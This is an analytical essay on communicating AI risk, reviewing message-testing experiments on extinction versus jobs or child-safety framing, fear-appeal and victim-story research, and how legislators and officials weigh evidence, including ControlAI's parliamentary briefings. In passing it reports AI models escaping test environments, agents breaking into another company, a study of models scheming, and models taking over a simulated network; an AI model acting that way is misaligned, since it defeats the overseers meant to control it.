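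Suppose a message about jobs would get 12 readers in 100 to write to their representative, and a message about extinction would get 10. A panel that perfectly judged which message was more effective would pick the jobs message every time, and the extinction message would look like a complete failure. Only a comparison with people who read neither message could show that both had worked.

The researchers wanted to know which messages would lead to action, such as signing a petition, but they recorded opinions about wording, and people may not be good at judging what would lead to action. Concern about an issue may also not lead to political action. Participants in the researchers' focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

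Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One of the mental health messages, about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average would have been zero. A single bad message could have lowered the average for extinction in the same way. The claim in the paper's abstract that existential risk was the worst theme "across all demographics" is overstated, because it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second-worst in some other groups.

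Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they say they want to mobilize the public behind rules that would reduce catastrophic risks. That aim gave them no obvious reason to want messages about extinction to do worse than others, but it helps explain why they measured how appealing a message was and didn't check whether it left readers better informed.

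### What British readers were willing to do

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action in a trial released in March 2026. It randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read different texts about AI harms, then asked what they were willing to do. The group registered its plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing their analysis after seeing the data.

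*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder, reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the resulting index of willingness to act, while human extinction scored 14, the lowest of the eleven harms. In its funding proposal on the website Manifund, Social Change Lab had said it planned to measure both intentions and real actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group.

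A score of 100 can't mean that everyone who read about the environment was fully prepared to act, so the index must be relative. That makes the gap between 100 and 14 hard to interpret. If average willingness were a hypothetical 4.2 on a 7-point scale after the environmental text and 3.9 after the extinction text, rescaling could stretch that small difference across nearly the whole index. A campaigner can't tell from the ranking alone whether switching from extinction to the environment would double the number of volunteers or increase it by 2%.

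The groups were also fairly small. If each person read about only one harm, each text had about 315 readers, and two harms would have to differ by around 0.16 standard deviations for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The order of harms ranked next to each other is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. Extinction's last place is more convincing because it appeared in two countries under two different methods.

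| Theme | Forced choice, United States, October 2025 | Index of willingness to act, Britain, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Not tested | 100 |
| Jobs | Highest | 58 |
| Children and relationships | High, for messages about children | 38, for harm to relationships |
| Extinction | Lowest | 14 |

Jobs look much weaker in the British trial. People there mentioned job loss first without prompting, but it was far from the best harm for making them willing to act, which fits what the American focus groups said about retraining. According to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*, Social Change Lab found that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but the environment ranked highest on the index of willingness to act.

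More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the trial. Signing is better evidence of commitment than a stated intention. However, the figure covers all participants, so it doesn't show that any particular text produced signatures. Signing also took little effort, and people had just been reading about what AI might do to them.

Both rankings may already be out of date. Anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers during the week when news coverage peaked of sexualized images made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The American test took place two months after newspapers reported that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, were suing OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. Neither test could reflect the reports of AI systems escaping control in the summer of 2026.

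### Does extinction distract from present harms?

People who work on bias, surveillance or job loss object that leading with extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Nature made this case in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran their headline experiments in the United States and Britain to test this complaint. Some participants saw headlines warning of catastrophe, and others saw headlines about AI's benefits or its immediate effects on society. The warnings made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which already concerned them much more.

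This is strong evidence against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry to divide among the dangers of AI. But an experiment on individual readers can't show whether talk of extinction crowds out other subjects in institutions. A newspaper has one front page, a legislature has time for only a few bills, and a foundation that funds work on extinction can't spend the same money on biased hiring software. To test for this effect, researchers would have to follow news coverage, bills and grants over several years.

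Still, the result suggests that a speaker who talks mainly about chatbots and children can also mention her fears about extinction without making her audience care less about the children.

### Why extinction might do badly

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, and they acknowledge that nobody has tested any of them directly on AI.

One suggested explanation for why messages about extinction did worse is that people push away reminders of their own death. This idea comes from terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. But in 2022 Richard Klein and colleagues reported that a large multi-lab study had failed to reproduce one of the theory's best-known results. The explanation also fits the message test poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also bring mass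 death to mind, and they did noticeably better than those about extinction.

They also point out that people underestimate exponential growth. This bias is well established. METR found that the length of software tasks that AI can complete was doubling every seven months. Anything that doubles at that rate grows more than 1,200-fold in six years, and few people would guess a number that large. A speaker can avoid this problem by stating the size of the change instead of the doubling time. But people don't need to calculate anything to understand a one-line message about extinction, so this bias explains the difficulty of a scenario like "AI 2027" better than it explains the test result.

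The most plausible of the three explanations is that people engage with what they can relate to their own lives. Most parents can picture a child growing attached to a chatbot, but nobody has any experience of superintelligence. One counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion although nobody had lived through such a war. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, extinction is a poor topic to open with mainly because it lacks familiar examples. Incidents like the OpenAI agents' break-in at another company could gradually provide some.

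Consistent with this, people in the British trial became more concerned about extinction after reading about AI in warfare than after reading about extinction itself. The text on warfare may have helped them see how AI could kill large numbers of people, which a bare claim about extinction doesn't explain. With groups of this size, the difference could be partly chance, but a writer who wants to discuss extinction can easily try describing one way it could happen before using the word.

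Another possible explanation is that people prefer problems they can do something about, but the message tests can't separate this from the other explanations. The technology founder's essay contrasts a small-town petition in Pennsylvania, which gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data center, with the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026. The essay treats this contrast as a real-life repeat of the trial's finding.

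The comparison is lopsided because the Pennsylvania residents had a specific project to stop, while the London marchers wanted the world's richest companies to slow down. The march was also about more than extinction. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops, and Transformer found that many marchers were worried about water use, artists' livelihoods or the power of technology companies.

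### Fear and a believable remedy

Psychologists have studied the effects of frightening messages for decades, mostly in health campaigns. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people respond to such messages in two steps. They first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If they are reassured, they stop paying attention. If they are alarmed, they look for a remedy and ask whether it would work and whether they could carry it out. If they answer yes to both, they try to reduce the danger. Otherwise they try to reduce their fear, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

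If a picture of a diseased lung comes with the number of a helpline that has helped thousands of people quit, a smoker who sees it can act on the danger. If he sees only the lung and has already failed to quit five times, he may look away.

Two reviews agree that frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy, but disagree about whether they work without one. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 127 papers with more than 27,000 participants. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behavior. The effect was about 0.43 when the message said that people could do what it recommended and that doing it would help, and 0.21 when it did not. They found no conditions under which fear backfired. In 2013 Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues included only experiments that varied the threat and the remedy separately and then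 measured behavior. In those few studies, a more frightening message changed behavior only when people also had a remedy they believed in.

AI catastrophe is a hard case under either reading. Smokers can quit and drivers can wear seat belts, but no individual can protect herself from a superintelligent AI. The remedies that experts propose, such as compulsory testing or a treaty, depend on governments. The most an individual can do is write to a representative, vote or join a campaign, and she may reasonably doubt that her letter will matter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of the book that Nate Soares co-wrote, implies a remedy for governments, which could stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, but it doesn't suggest anything an individual reader could do.

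A speaker should therefore make a specific request that she expects to help, and give evidence that such requests sometimes succeed.

Hope is the usual alternative to fear. Maskell (2022), writing about climate messages, explains that both emotions arise from an uncertain future, but fear inclines people to protect themselves, while hope inclines them to work toward a goal. Experiments on climate messages give little support for treating either emotion as the answer. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published a test of eleven approaches on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. A gloomy text was best at getting people to share information on social media. People could also do a tedious task to have real trees planted. None of the eleven approaches made them do more of it, and several made them do less.

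Other climate research also found small effects on opinion and weak effects on actions that take money or effort. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six of them changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, 2025) tested 17 ways of getting people to share information and take action. It is more hopeful, concluding that the most successful could easily be turned into tools for climate communicators. The choice between a frightening and a hopeful message about AI probably matters less than the arguments over tone suggest.

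Anger may do more than fear or hope to make people act. In the Social Change Lab trial, people who felt angry, close to the harm or concerned for others were more willing to act. Anxiety and fatalism did not predict willingness to act. Similarly, Nicholas Valentino and colleagues reported in 2011 that anger moved people to take part in American elections more reliably than anxiety did. But the Social Change Lab trial did not assign people to be angry, so those who already cared about politics may have been both angrier and more willing to act.

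Even if anger leads people to act, it may make them harder to inform. In experiments that Michael MacKuen and colleagues published in 2010, anxious people looked at opposing views and became more open to compromise, while angry people fell back on their existing convictions. A protest organizer may accept that tradeoff, but someone trying to help an audience judge uncertain evidence should be wary of it.

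### Stories with a victim

Campaigners often advise telling a story about one person. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that readers found the story of an identifiable victim of an AI-designed nerve agent the most compelling of several stories about harm from AI. The post therefore recommends vivid examples. It suggests, for instance, that people will find it easier to imagine AI systems earning money and renting computers until there are billions of copies than to see the danger in a strange technical request.

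The result supports the advice less than it seems to. Having a victim wasn't the only difference between the winning story and the others. It described a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports, so its writer could choose the most gripping events. Nerve agents are also frightening even without a named victim. And how compelling people find a story differs from how much it changes their beliefs.

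The evidence that people give more when they read about a single victim is weaker than it once seemed. In 2007 Deborah Small and colleagues gave people five dollars and asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 for those who read statistics about millions of people. Those who saw both gave $1.43. But a 2016 meta-analysis of research on identifiable victims by Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley found an average correlation of just 0.05, and when Maximilian Maier and colleagues later repeated the 2007 experiment, they found no advantage for the single victim.

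A real case can still show readers how a harm comes about, but it can also make the harm seem more common than it is. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a story about a teenager's death leads people to overestimate how often such deaths happen, and they recommend using such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A writer who wants to inform readers should tell the story and then say how often anything like it has happened, or that nobody knows. If the victim is imaginary, the writer should say so at the start.

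### Should people who fear catastrophe talk about jobs instead?

Most people tell pollsters that they worry about AI, but few rank it among the most important issues, and politicians can ignore a worry that doesn't affect how people vote. The advice to lead with near-term harms depends on the claim, made by Trippenbach and colleagues, that anger over jobs and children can make AI matter at elections. They also argue that the resulting rules could cover much more than the original complaint. A legislature that wants safer chatbots for teenagers might require testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors could later use the same measures to look for systems that deceive their operators or help to build weapons.

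The technology founder's essay cites Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. Molly Russell, a 14-year-old, killed herself in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm on social media. Her father's campaign began with the content that children see, but Parliament passed a law that regulates how platforms work, and ministers have since moved to bring AI chatbots under it. The founder thinks AI rules could expand in the same way but calls this "unproven".

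Laws passed in response to a specific harm have sometimes reached beyond it and sometimes covered little else. In the early 1960s the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. The outcry revived a stalled American bill, and from 1962 companies had to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe, although thalidomide's effectiveness had never been the problem. In 1987 a newspaper published the video rental history of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress responded with a law that protected the privacy of video rentals, but decades later it had still not passed a general privacy law.

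The two cases differ in that a broader drug bill was already pending when the scandal broke. This may suggest that people who want broad AI rules need to draft them before the next scandal, but two cases can't establish that. The Online Safety Act also grew from one harm done by online platforms to others, which is a much smaller step than moving from chatbots and teenagers to the loss of control over future systems.

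Some laws on catastrophic risk have passed without obviously relying on mobilizing people around everyday harms. In 2025 California required the leading AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York followed in December and Illinois in July 2026, with Illinois also requiring yearly independent audits. California's law grew out of a bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024 and an expert report he then commissioned. The essay presents it alongside a law on companion chatbots from the same session, as if both came from the same pressure. The passage of California's catastrophic-risk law counts against the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that mobilizing people around everyday harms is "necessary". In Britain, too, campaigners have won the support of over a hundred parliamentarians with briefings about extinction.

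Critics of the strategy worry that it will win the wrong measures. Stopping a data center may save a town's water but send the same computers to another state. An age limit protects children from a chatbot but doesn't show whether a more capable model would help someone make a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that campaigns could stall after winning such measures, and that the measures might calm the public without giving governments any new ability to oversee AI. LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast* (2026) predicts that public pressure will mostly make politicians chase the public mood.

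Which harm a message should lead with depends on the measure a campaigner wants. Independent testing serves both people who fear for their children and people who fear extinction, so support from either group helps. But someone angry about her electricity bill has no particular reason to ask for a treaty to slow the development of superintelligence. 80,000 Hours' *Feel powerless about AI risk?* argues that the American government could stop a race toward superintelligence if it made that its top priority, which would require the public to care intensely about that danger in particular. Campaigners who want such a treaty will have to argue for it directly, even if that is a less effective way to open a message.

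A louder campaign may also make AI more partisan. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and tracked their signatures on real petitions. They found widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, but they conclude, in the paper's subtitle, that politicizing AI "reduces mobilization potential". A campaign that makes job losses one party's issue could therefore lose supporters.

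The other main criticism is about honesty. For some groups, present harms are the real concern. The organizers quoted in AI Now Institute's *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy*, for example, want people to see AI as something that affects their material lives. But if a speaker is deeply worried about extinction and talks only about water use because a survey found that message effective, her audience will misunderstand why she is giving the speech and what she hopes they will support next, even if every fact in it is true.

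*How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, already objects to groups that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. It cites a large British study in which messages about extinction did badly and those about warfare and the environment did better, and warns readers to expect "a flood of messages" on the latter two subjects. A reader who accepts this has a reason to discount a message about AI weapons before hearing the evidence, even one from someone who has worked on AI weapons for years.

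The results from Hoes and Gilardi suggest that campaigners don't need to hide anything. If talk of catastrophe leaves concern about present harms intact, a speaker can open with the harm her audience knows and still say what worries her most:

> Many parents worry about what chatbots say to their children. I do too, though my biggest fear is that people will lose control of much more capable systems. American law doesn't require independent testing before a company releases either kind of system. I hope you'll ask your representative to support requiring it, because the same testers could look for both problems.

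This version might win fewer supporters than one that leaves out the second sentence, but the people who signed up would know what they were joining. Nobody has tested the two against each other.

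## How do legislators and officials take in evidence about AI?

A British member of Parliament (MP) usually has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports that hardly any of these offices has someone with time to research AI. Its author, García Martínez, is a policy adviser at ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. She estimates that 80 to 85 percent of the lawmakers she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for tasks like writing a speech.

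Schiff and Schiff (2024) point out in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* that some American state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. Having staff doesn't guarantee good information, though. In 2019 Alexander Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues reported that senior staff in Congress often misjudged what their own constituents wanted, and that those who relied more on business and conservative groups made larger errors. In Britain, several lawmakers told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks.

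Unlike voters, legislators also have to defend their decisions in public. An MP who signs a statement about extinction may have to explain it to a local reporter the same afternoon. García Martínez therefore favors arguments that a lawmaker can repeat from memory, such as "AI is grown, not built," which means that developers train a system on data instead of writing its abilities line by line. But a lawmaker who remembers only that phrase can't explain why it makes any particular danger likely.

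Many officials feel poorly prepared to deal with AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of about 500 local elected officials in 2022 and about 500 in 2023, before and after the release of ChatGPT. Only 30 percent felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 52 percent did not. Support for regulating AI nevertheless rose from 56 to 74 percent between the two surveys, and from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans.

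### An experiment with 7,300 legislators' offices

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what gets legislators' attention. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, randomly assigning each office a message. Some messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest, for comparison, only described the think tank and linked to its website. Each kind of message came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and social effects. Every email also invited the legislator to a webinar.

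The researchers measured engagement by counting link clicks, webinar registrations and attendance. Expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent, compared with the description of the think tank. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Legislators were equally interested in ethics and economics. Offices in better-resourced legislatures responded more, as did those in states with less experience of AI policy.

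The percentages are relative, so they may make the differences sound larger than they are. If each kind of message went to a third of the offices, and 3 percent of those sent the comparison email responded, about 73 offices would have responded to that email, 93 to expert information and 98 to a story. A campaigner who sent a story instead of expert information would have gained about five responses from more than 2,400 offices.

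Opening the email didn't count as engagement. A click is better evidence of interest, but it shows only that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to see more, not that anyone read the fact sheet, understood it or changed a position. In their 2024 article, Schiff and Schiff call stories "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggest that stories help legislators learn about the issue, but the experiment measured neither persuasion nor learning. The comparison was also easy to beat, since few people click to learn more about a think tank.

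Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that story-based messages could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. So a story that gets a campaign more clicks may still lose legislators' support.

A later trial, reported in *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* by Scott, Collier and colleagues, came closer to measuring use by tracking how often state legislators used research in public statements. It built on earlier findings that policymakers use research most when it is timely, relevant and brief, and when they can talk with the researchers. Emails that put legislators in touch with researchers increased how often they used research in their statements, though politicians can cite a study because it serves their purposes.

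### Does more evidence help?

Research on Danish politicians suggests that packing a briefing on AI risk with evidence would mostly impress lawmakers who already agree, rather than persuade skeptical ones.

In November 2014 Martin Baekgaard and colleagues surveyed 954 Danish city councilors, 39 percent of the country's total. In one experiment, councilors saw invented figures on parents' satisfaction with two schools and said which school did better. At one school 84 percent of parents were satisfied and at the other 75 percent, so the question had a right answer. But councilors saw only raw counts and had to work out the percentages themselves.

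When the researchers called the schools A and B, about three-quarters of councilors answered correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. Other councilors saw the same figures with one school labeled public and the other private, a distinction that Danish politicians argue about constantly. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, 84 to 98 percent of councilors answered correctly when the figures fitted their views, compared with 38 to 61 percent of those whose views clashed most with the figures.

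The researchers expected that more evidence would make attitudes matter less. They gave councilors one, three or five sets of figures on rehabilitation after injuries, all favoring the same provider. When the private provider did better, the gap in correct answers between supporters and opponents of private services grew from 28 percentage points with one set of figures to 50 with five. The success rate of councilors who liked the answer rose from 77 to 92 percent, while those who disliked it did about as badly with five sets as with one. The pattern looked similar when the public provider did better, but that result could easily have been chance.

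Under Bayes' rule, a councilor who has seen many good private schools can reasonably doubt a study that favors public ones. That only partly defends the councilors here, because they were asked which school did better in the figures provided. It also doesn't explain why more figures widened the gap. The politicians' bias was broadly similar to that of ordinary Danes.

Politicians may be harder than other people to help interpret evidence accurately, however. In *Motivated reasoning and policy information*, Julian Christensen and Donald Moynihan asked some politicians to justify their answers, which often makes people reason more carefully. These politicians relied more on their existing attitudes and made more mistakes than the others. Perhaps this is because politicians are used to justifying positions they already hold. A staff member who wants a lawmaker's unbiased reading of a test result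 should probably ask for it in private, before the lawmaker has taken a side.

Fear of being caught in an error may make legislators more accurate. In a 2015 paper, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported sending state legislators letters about the damage fact-checkers could do to their reputations. Legislators who got the letters were less likely to have the accuracy of their statements publicly questioned afterward.

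The results in Lee (2021), *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, are more encouraging. Lee showed American state and local policymakers established expert findings on three policy debates. Some findings were awkward for Republicans and others for Democrats. In both cases, policymakers' beliefs and policy preferences moved toward the evidence.

The results are less contradictory than they look because the two groups received evidence in different forms. The Danish councilors had to draw a conclusion from a table, so they could err in the direction they preferred, while Lee's policymakers were given the experts' conclusion. A briefing on an AI test should therefore explain the result in words, with the figures underneath for readers who want to check them. But Lee used settled findings, and a lawmaker who hears that experts disagree about AI catastrophe has no single conclusion to move toward.

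Legislators may also be less willing to follow experts on AI than before. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff) combines a survey of 129 state legislative offices with case studies of laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Between 2019 and 2022 the parties often cooperated on AI, partly because legislators deferred to academics and other nonpartisan experts. Cooperation became harder as lobbyists organized, as bills moved from setting up study groups to imposing rules, and as AI became tied to issues on which the parties already had fixed positions. Only about 2 percent of the offices invited to the survey replied, so the case studies are the stronger evidence.

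### How officials read a study result

Officials who run programs see more studies than most legislators do. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) tested how well such officials learn from studies. The participants were 400 people at the World Bank, the Inter-American Development Bank and the banks' workshops. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Participants estimated how much a program, such as free school meals, would increase school enrollment, and said how sure they were. Then they saw new study results and estimated again.

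Vivalt and Coville compared their answers with what Bayes' rule recommends:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = variance of the old belief / (variance of the old belief + variance of the study result)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so it is larger when a belief or a study is less certain. Suppose an official thinks school meals raise enrollment by 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1, and a new study finds an increase of 4 points. If the study is precise, with a standard deviation of 0.5, then k is 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and her estimate should rise to 3.6. If the study is rough, with a standard deviation of 2, then k is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2 and her estimate should rise only to 2.4.

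In the experiment, people treated precise and imprecise studies too similarly, although this result was not statistically significant in every test. They also changed their estimates more when a result was better than they had expected than when it was worse. Vivalt and Coville calculated how both biases would affect someone who read six studies, a typical number for a topic in their field. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 points instead of 4.1 and give a 95 percent range 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2. The policymakers were no more biased than the researchers, but they began more optimistic about the programs and more certain, despite knowing less about them.

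In another part of the study, participants helped decide how to spend a small amount of real money. When the results for a cash program came with wide ranges of uncertainty, participants gave the program 8.4 percentage points less of the money and gave further research 5.7 points more. This suggests that officials can use a range when it is relevant to a decision they are making.

People also responded more sensibly to precision when they saw the number of participants in a study instead of the equivalent range. This is another reason to report an AI test as "12 of 12 attempts" and not as a percentage. The bias toward good news is harder to apply to AI. Good news about school meals meant that a program worked, but an official who wants stricter AI rules may welcome a frightening test result more than a reassuring one. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri found in *Biased Policy Professionals* that ideology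 biased how British and World Bank officials read evidence.

Evidence changes policy most easily when it comes with an action officials can take. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues told Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and gave them template letters to use. This raised the chance that a municipality would send such letters by about 10 percentage points. The letters were cheap and had already worked elsewhere, and mayors could send them without settling any argument about the future. Evidence of AI risk usually describes a danger without offering officials a remedy.

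### ControlAI's briefings

Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, García Martínez, usually with a colleague, briefed more than 70 British lawmakers from several parties. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The briefings took about 45 minutes each.

She uses an authority-first opening, telling lawmakers who is concerned about AI before explaining why. She quotes the 2023 statement on extinction, hands over the list of signatories, explains who the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are, and points out the heads of the leading AI companies. Some lawmakers notice Bill Gates's name. She then explains what worries these people and how companies develop AI. She advises against opening with "AI poses an extinction risk" because the lawmaker will ask how, and an unknown adviser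 from a campaign group then has to prove it.

She supports the case with newspaper articles and a YouGov poll for ControlAI, in which 87 percent of respondents in Britain wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before releasing them. Lawmakers often asked to keep the articles. The articles and the poll show lawmakers that voters care about the subject, but they are not evidence that AI is dangerous.

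One in three of the lawmakers publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, in which the group says that AI poses an extinction risk and calls for regulation of the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had signed on, although people had warned the group that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded. García Martínez points out that politicians are polite and rarely call a meeting a waste of time, so she judges success by what they do, such as signing, introducing her to colleagues or offering to host an event. This makes her results more informative than a survey taken at the end of each meeting.

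Still, this is an advocate's account of her own work, and it has no comparison group. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about AI are probably more open to the case than those who ignore the invitation. The one-in-three figure doesn't show that the authority-first opening works better than another, because she didn't randomly assign lawmakers to hear different openings. Some lawmakers may also have signed without understanding the argument.

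The political scientist Adam Zelizer ran a fairer test. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, he describes briefing about 75 legislators in a southern American state on behalf of a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and randomly chose four for each legislator, so he could compare support for the same bill among legislators who had heard the briefing and those who had not. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer, 2018) reports that the briefings increased support. By contrast, in an experiment that Yan published in 2020, a phone call from an interest group's staff made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill. ControlAI also briefs lawmakers in meetings, but it is a campaign group, whereas Zelizer worked on behalf of the legislators' own colleagues.

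ControlAI has since drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, and the MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but that the government said a ban was not the right approach. These are not the same 70 or so lawmakers whom García Martínez briefed. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would not get much further.

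It is hard to say how much of this support came from the briefings. They may have prepared lawmakers to take the subject seriously, but Sobel introduced his bill just after a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all reported that their models had got out of test environments or done something similar. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill to ban superintelligence was also under way in the United States.

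### Three ways to open a briefing

| Opening | First sentence | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Authority-first | In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. | Aren't they just hyping their products? |
| Evidence-first | With their safeguards off, two AI models took over the government's hardest simulated company network in all 23 runs that finished. | Could they do that to a real company? |
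| Rebuttal-based | You may have heard that we can always switch AI off. | I hadn't, but can't we? |

Opening with a list of worried experts suits a briefer who lacks credentials and a lawmaker who is short of time. The lawmaker can check the names in a minute and can defend the list in public more easily than a technical argument. But the list only shows that some well-informed people are worried. A lawmaker who meets an equally eminent skeptic the following week will have no way to decide which experts to believe. The briefer can prevent this by saying at the start that other experts disagree, though this makes the list less persuasive.

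Some of the people cited as evidence may also seem to support more than they agreed to. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti of ControlAI argues for a ban by citing warnings from researchers, Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies. But when those company heads called in September 2026 for AI development to be paced, Miotti dismissed slowing down as useless against the extinction threat. He could fairly reply that company heads may be reliable about the danger but biased by self-interest about the remedy. Lawmakers should still hear that the company heads have asked for a slower pace, not a ban. Hinton and Bengio did go further, signing an open letter in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

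Opening a briefing with evidence requires more explanation. García Martínez warns against telling people that AI systems can scheme before explaining how they work. After explaining this, she uses a 2024 study by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, and a video of under two minutes showing its main results. In most of that study's tests, the researchers told the models to pursue a goal at all costs, and a briefer should mention this before a skeptical aide finds it.

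ControlAI's briefers answer objections as they arise rather than opening with rebuttals. When a lawmaker suggests that company heads are exaggerating the risks to attract investment, they reply that Hinton left Google so he could speak about them, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. This is a good answer because those people made sacrifices to give their warnings.

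Other answers are weaker. One lawmaker said that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm. They don't, but that doesn't show how often a board would fail with this much at stake. Some lawmakers doubted that governments could control AI when they couldn't even remove videos of suicides from the internet. She replies that this is a reason to act before the technology spreads. That supports acting early but doesn't show that these governments would do any better.

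She also argues that AI companies should have to show that their products are safe before the public can use them, as engineers must for bridges, medicines and aircraft. Lawmakers can easily follow and repeat this argument, but its weakness is the assumption that AI is comparable to those products. Nobody disputes that bridges and aircraft can be dangerous, because people have died in collapses and crashes. Someone who thinks advanced AI is closer to ordinary software will reject the comparison, and the briefer will then have to present evidence of the danger.

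A finding from the AI Security Institute is probably the best way to open a briefing for a British lawmaker. The finding has an authority behind it, the institute sells nothing, and an MP can question ministers about it. The briefer should know the conditions of the test, since the lawmaker is likely to ask about them next. No experiment has compared this opening with ControlAI's.

### The International AI Safety Report

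A lawmaker who wants something more neutral than a campaigner's briefing can turn to the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes existing research and does not recommend policies. Governments commissioned it at the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contributed to the first full report, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The panel commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers made the final decisions.

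The senior advisers to the 2025 International AI Safety Report disagree about a great deal. They included Geoffrey Hinton and also Arvind Narayanan, who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable for governments to use. According to the report, some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is a fair description, and it shows officials that they shouldn't treat either extreme as the agreed view. But the report doesn't give the number of experts who held each view, so officials can't tell whether experts were evenly split or nearly all agreed.

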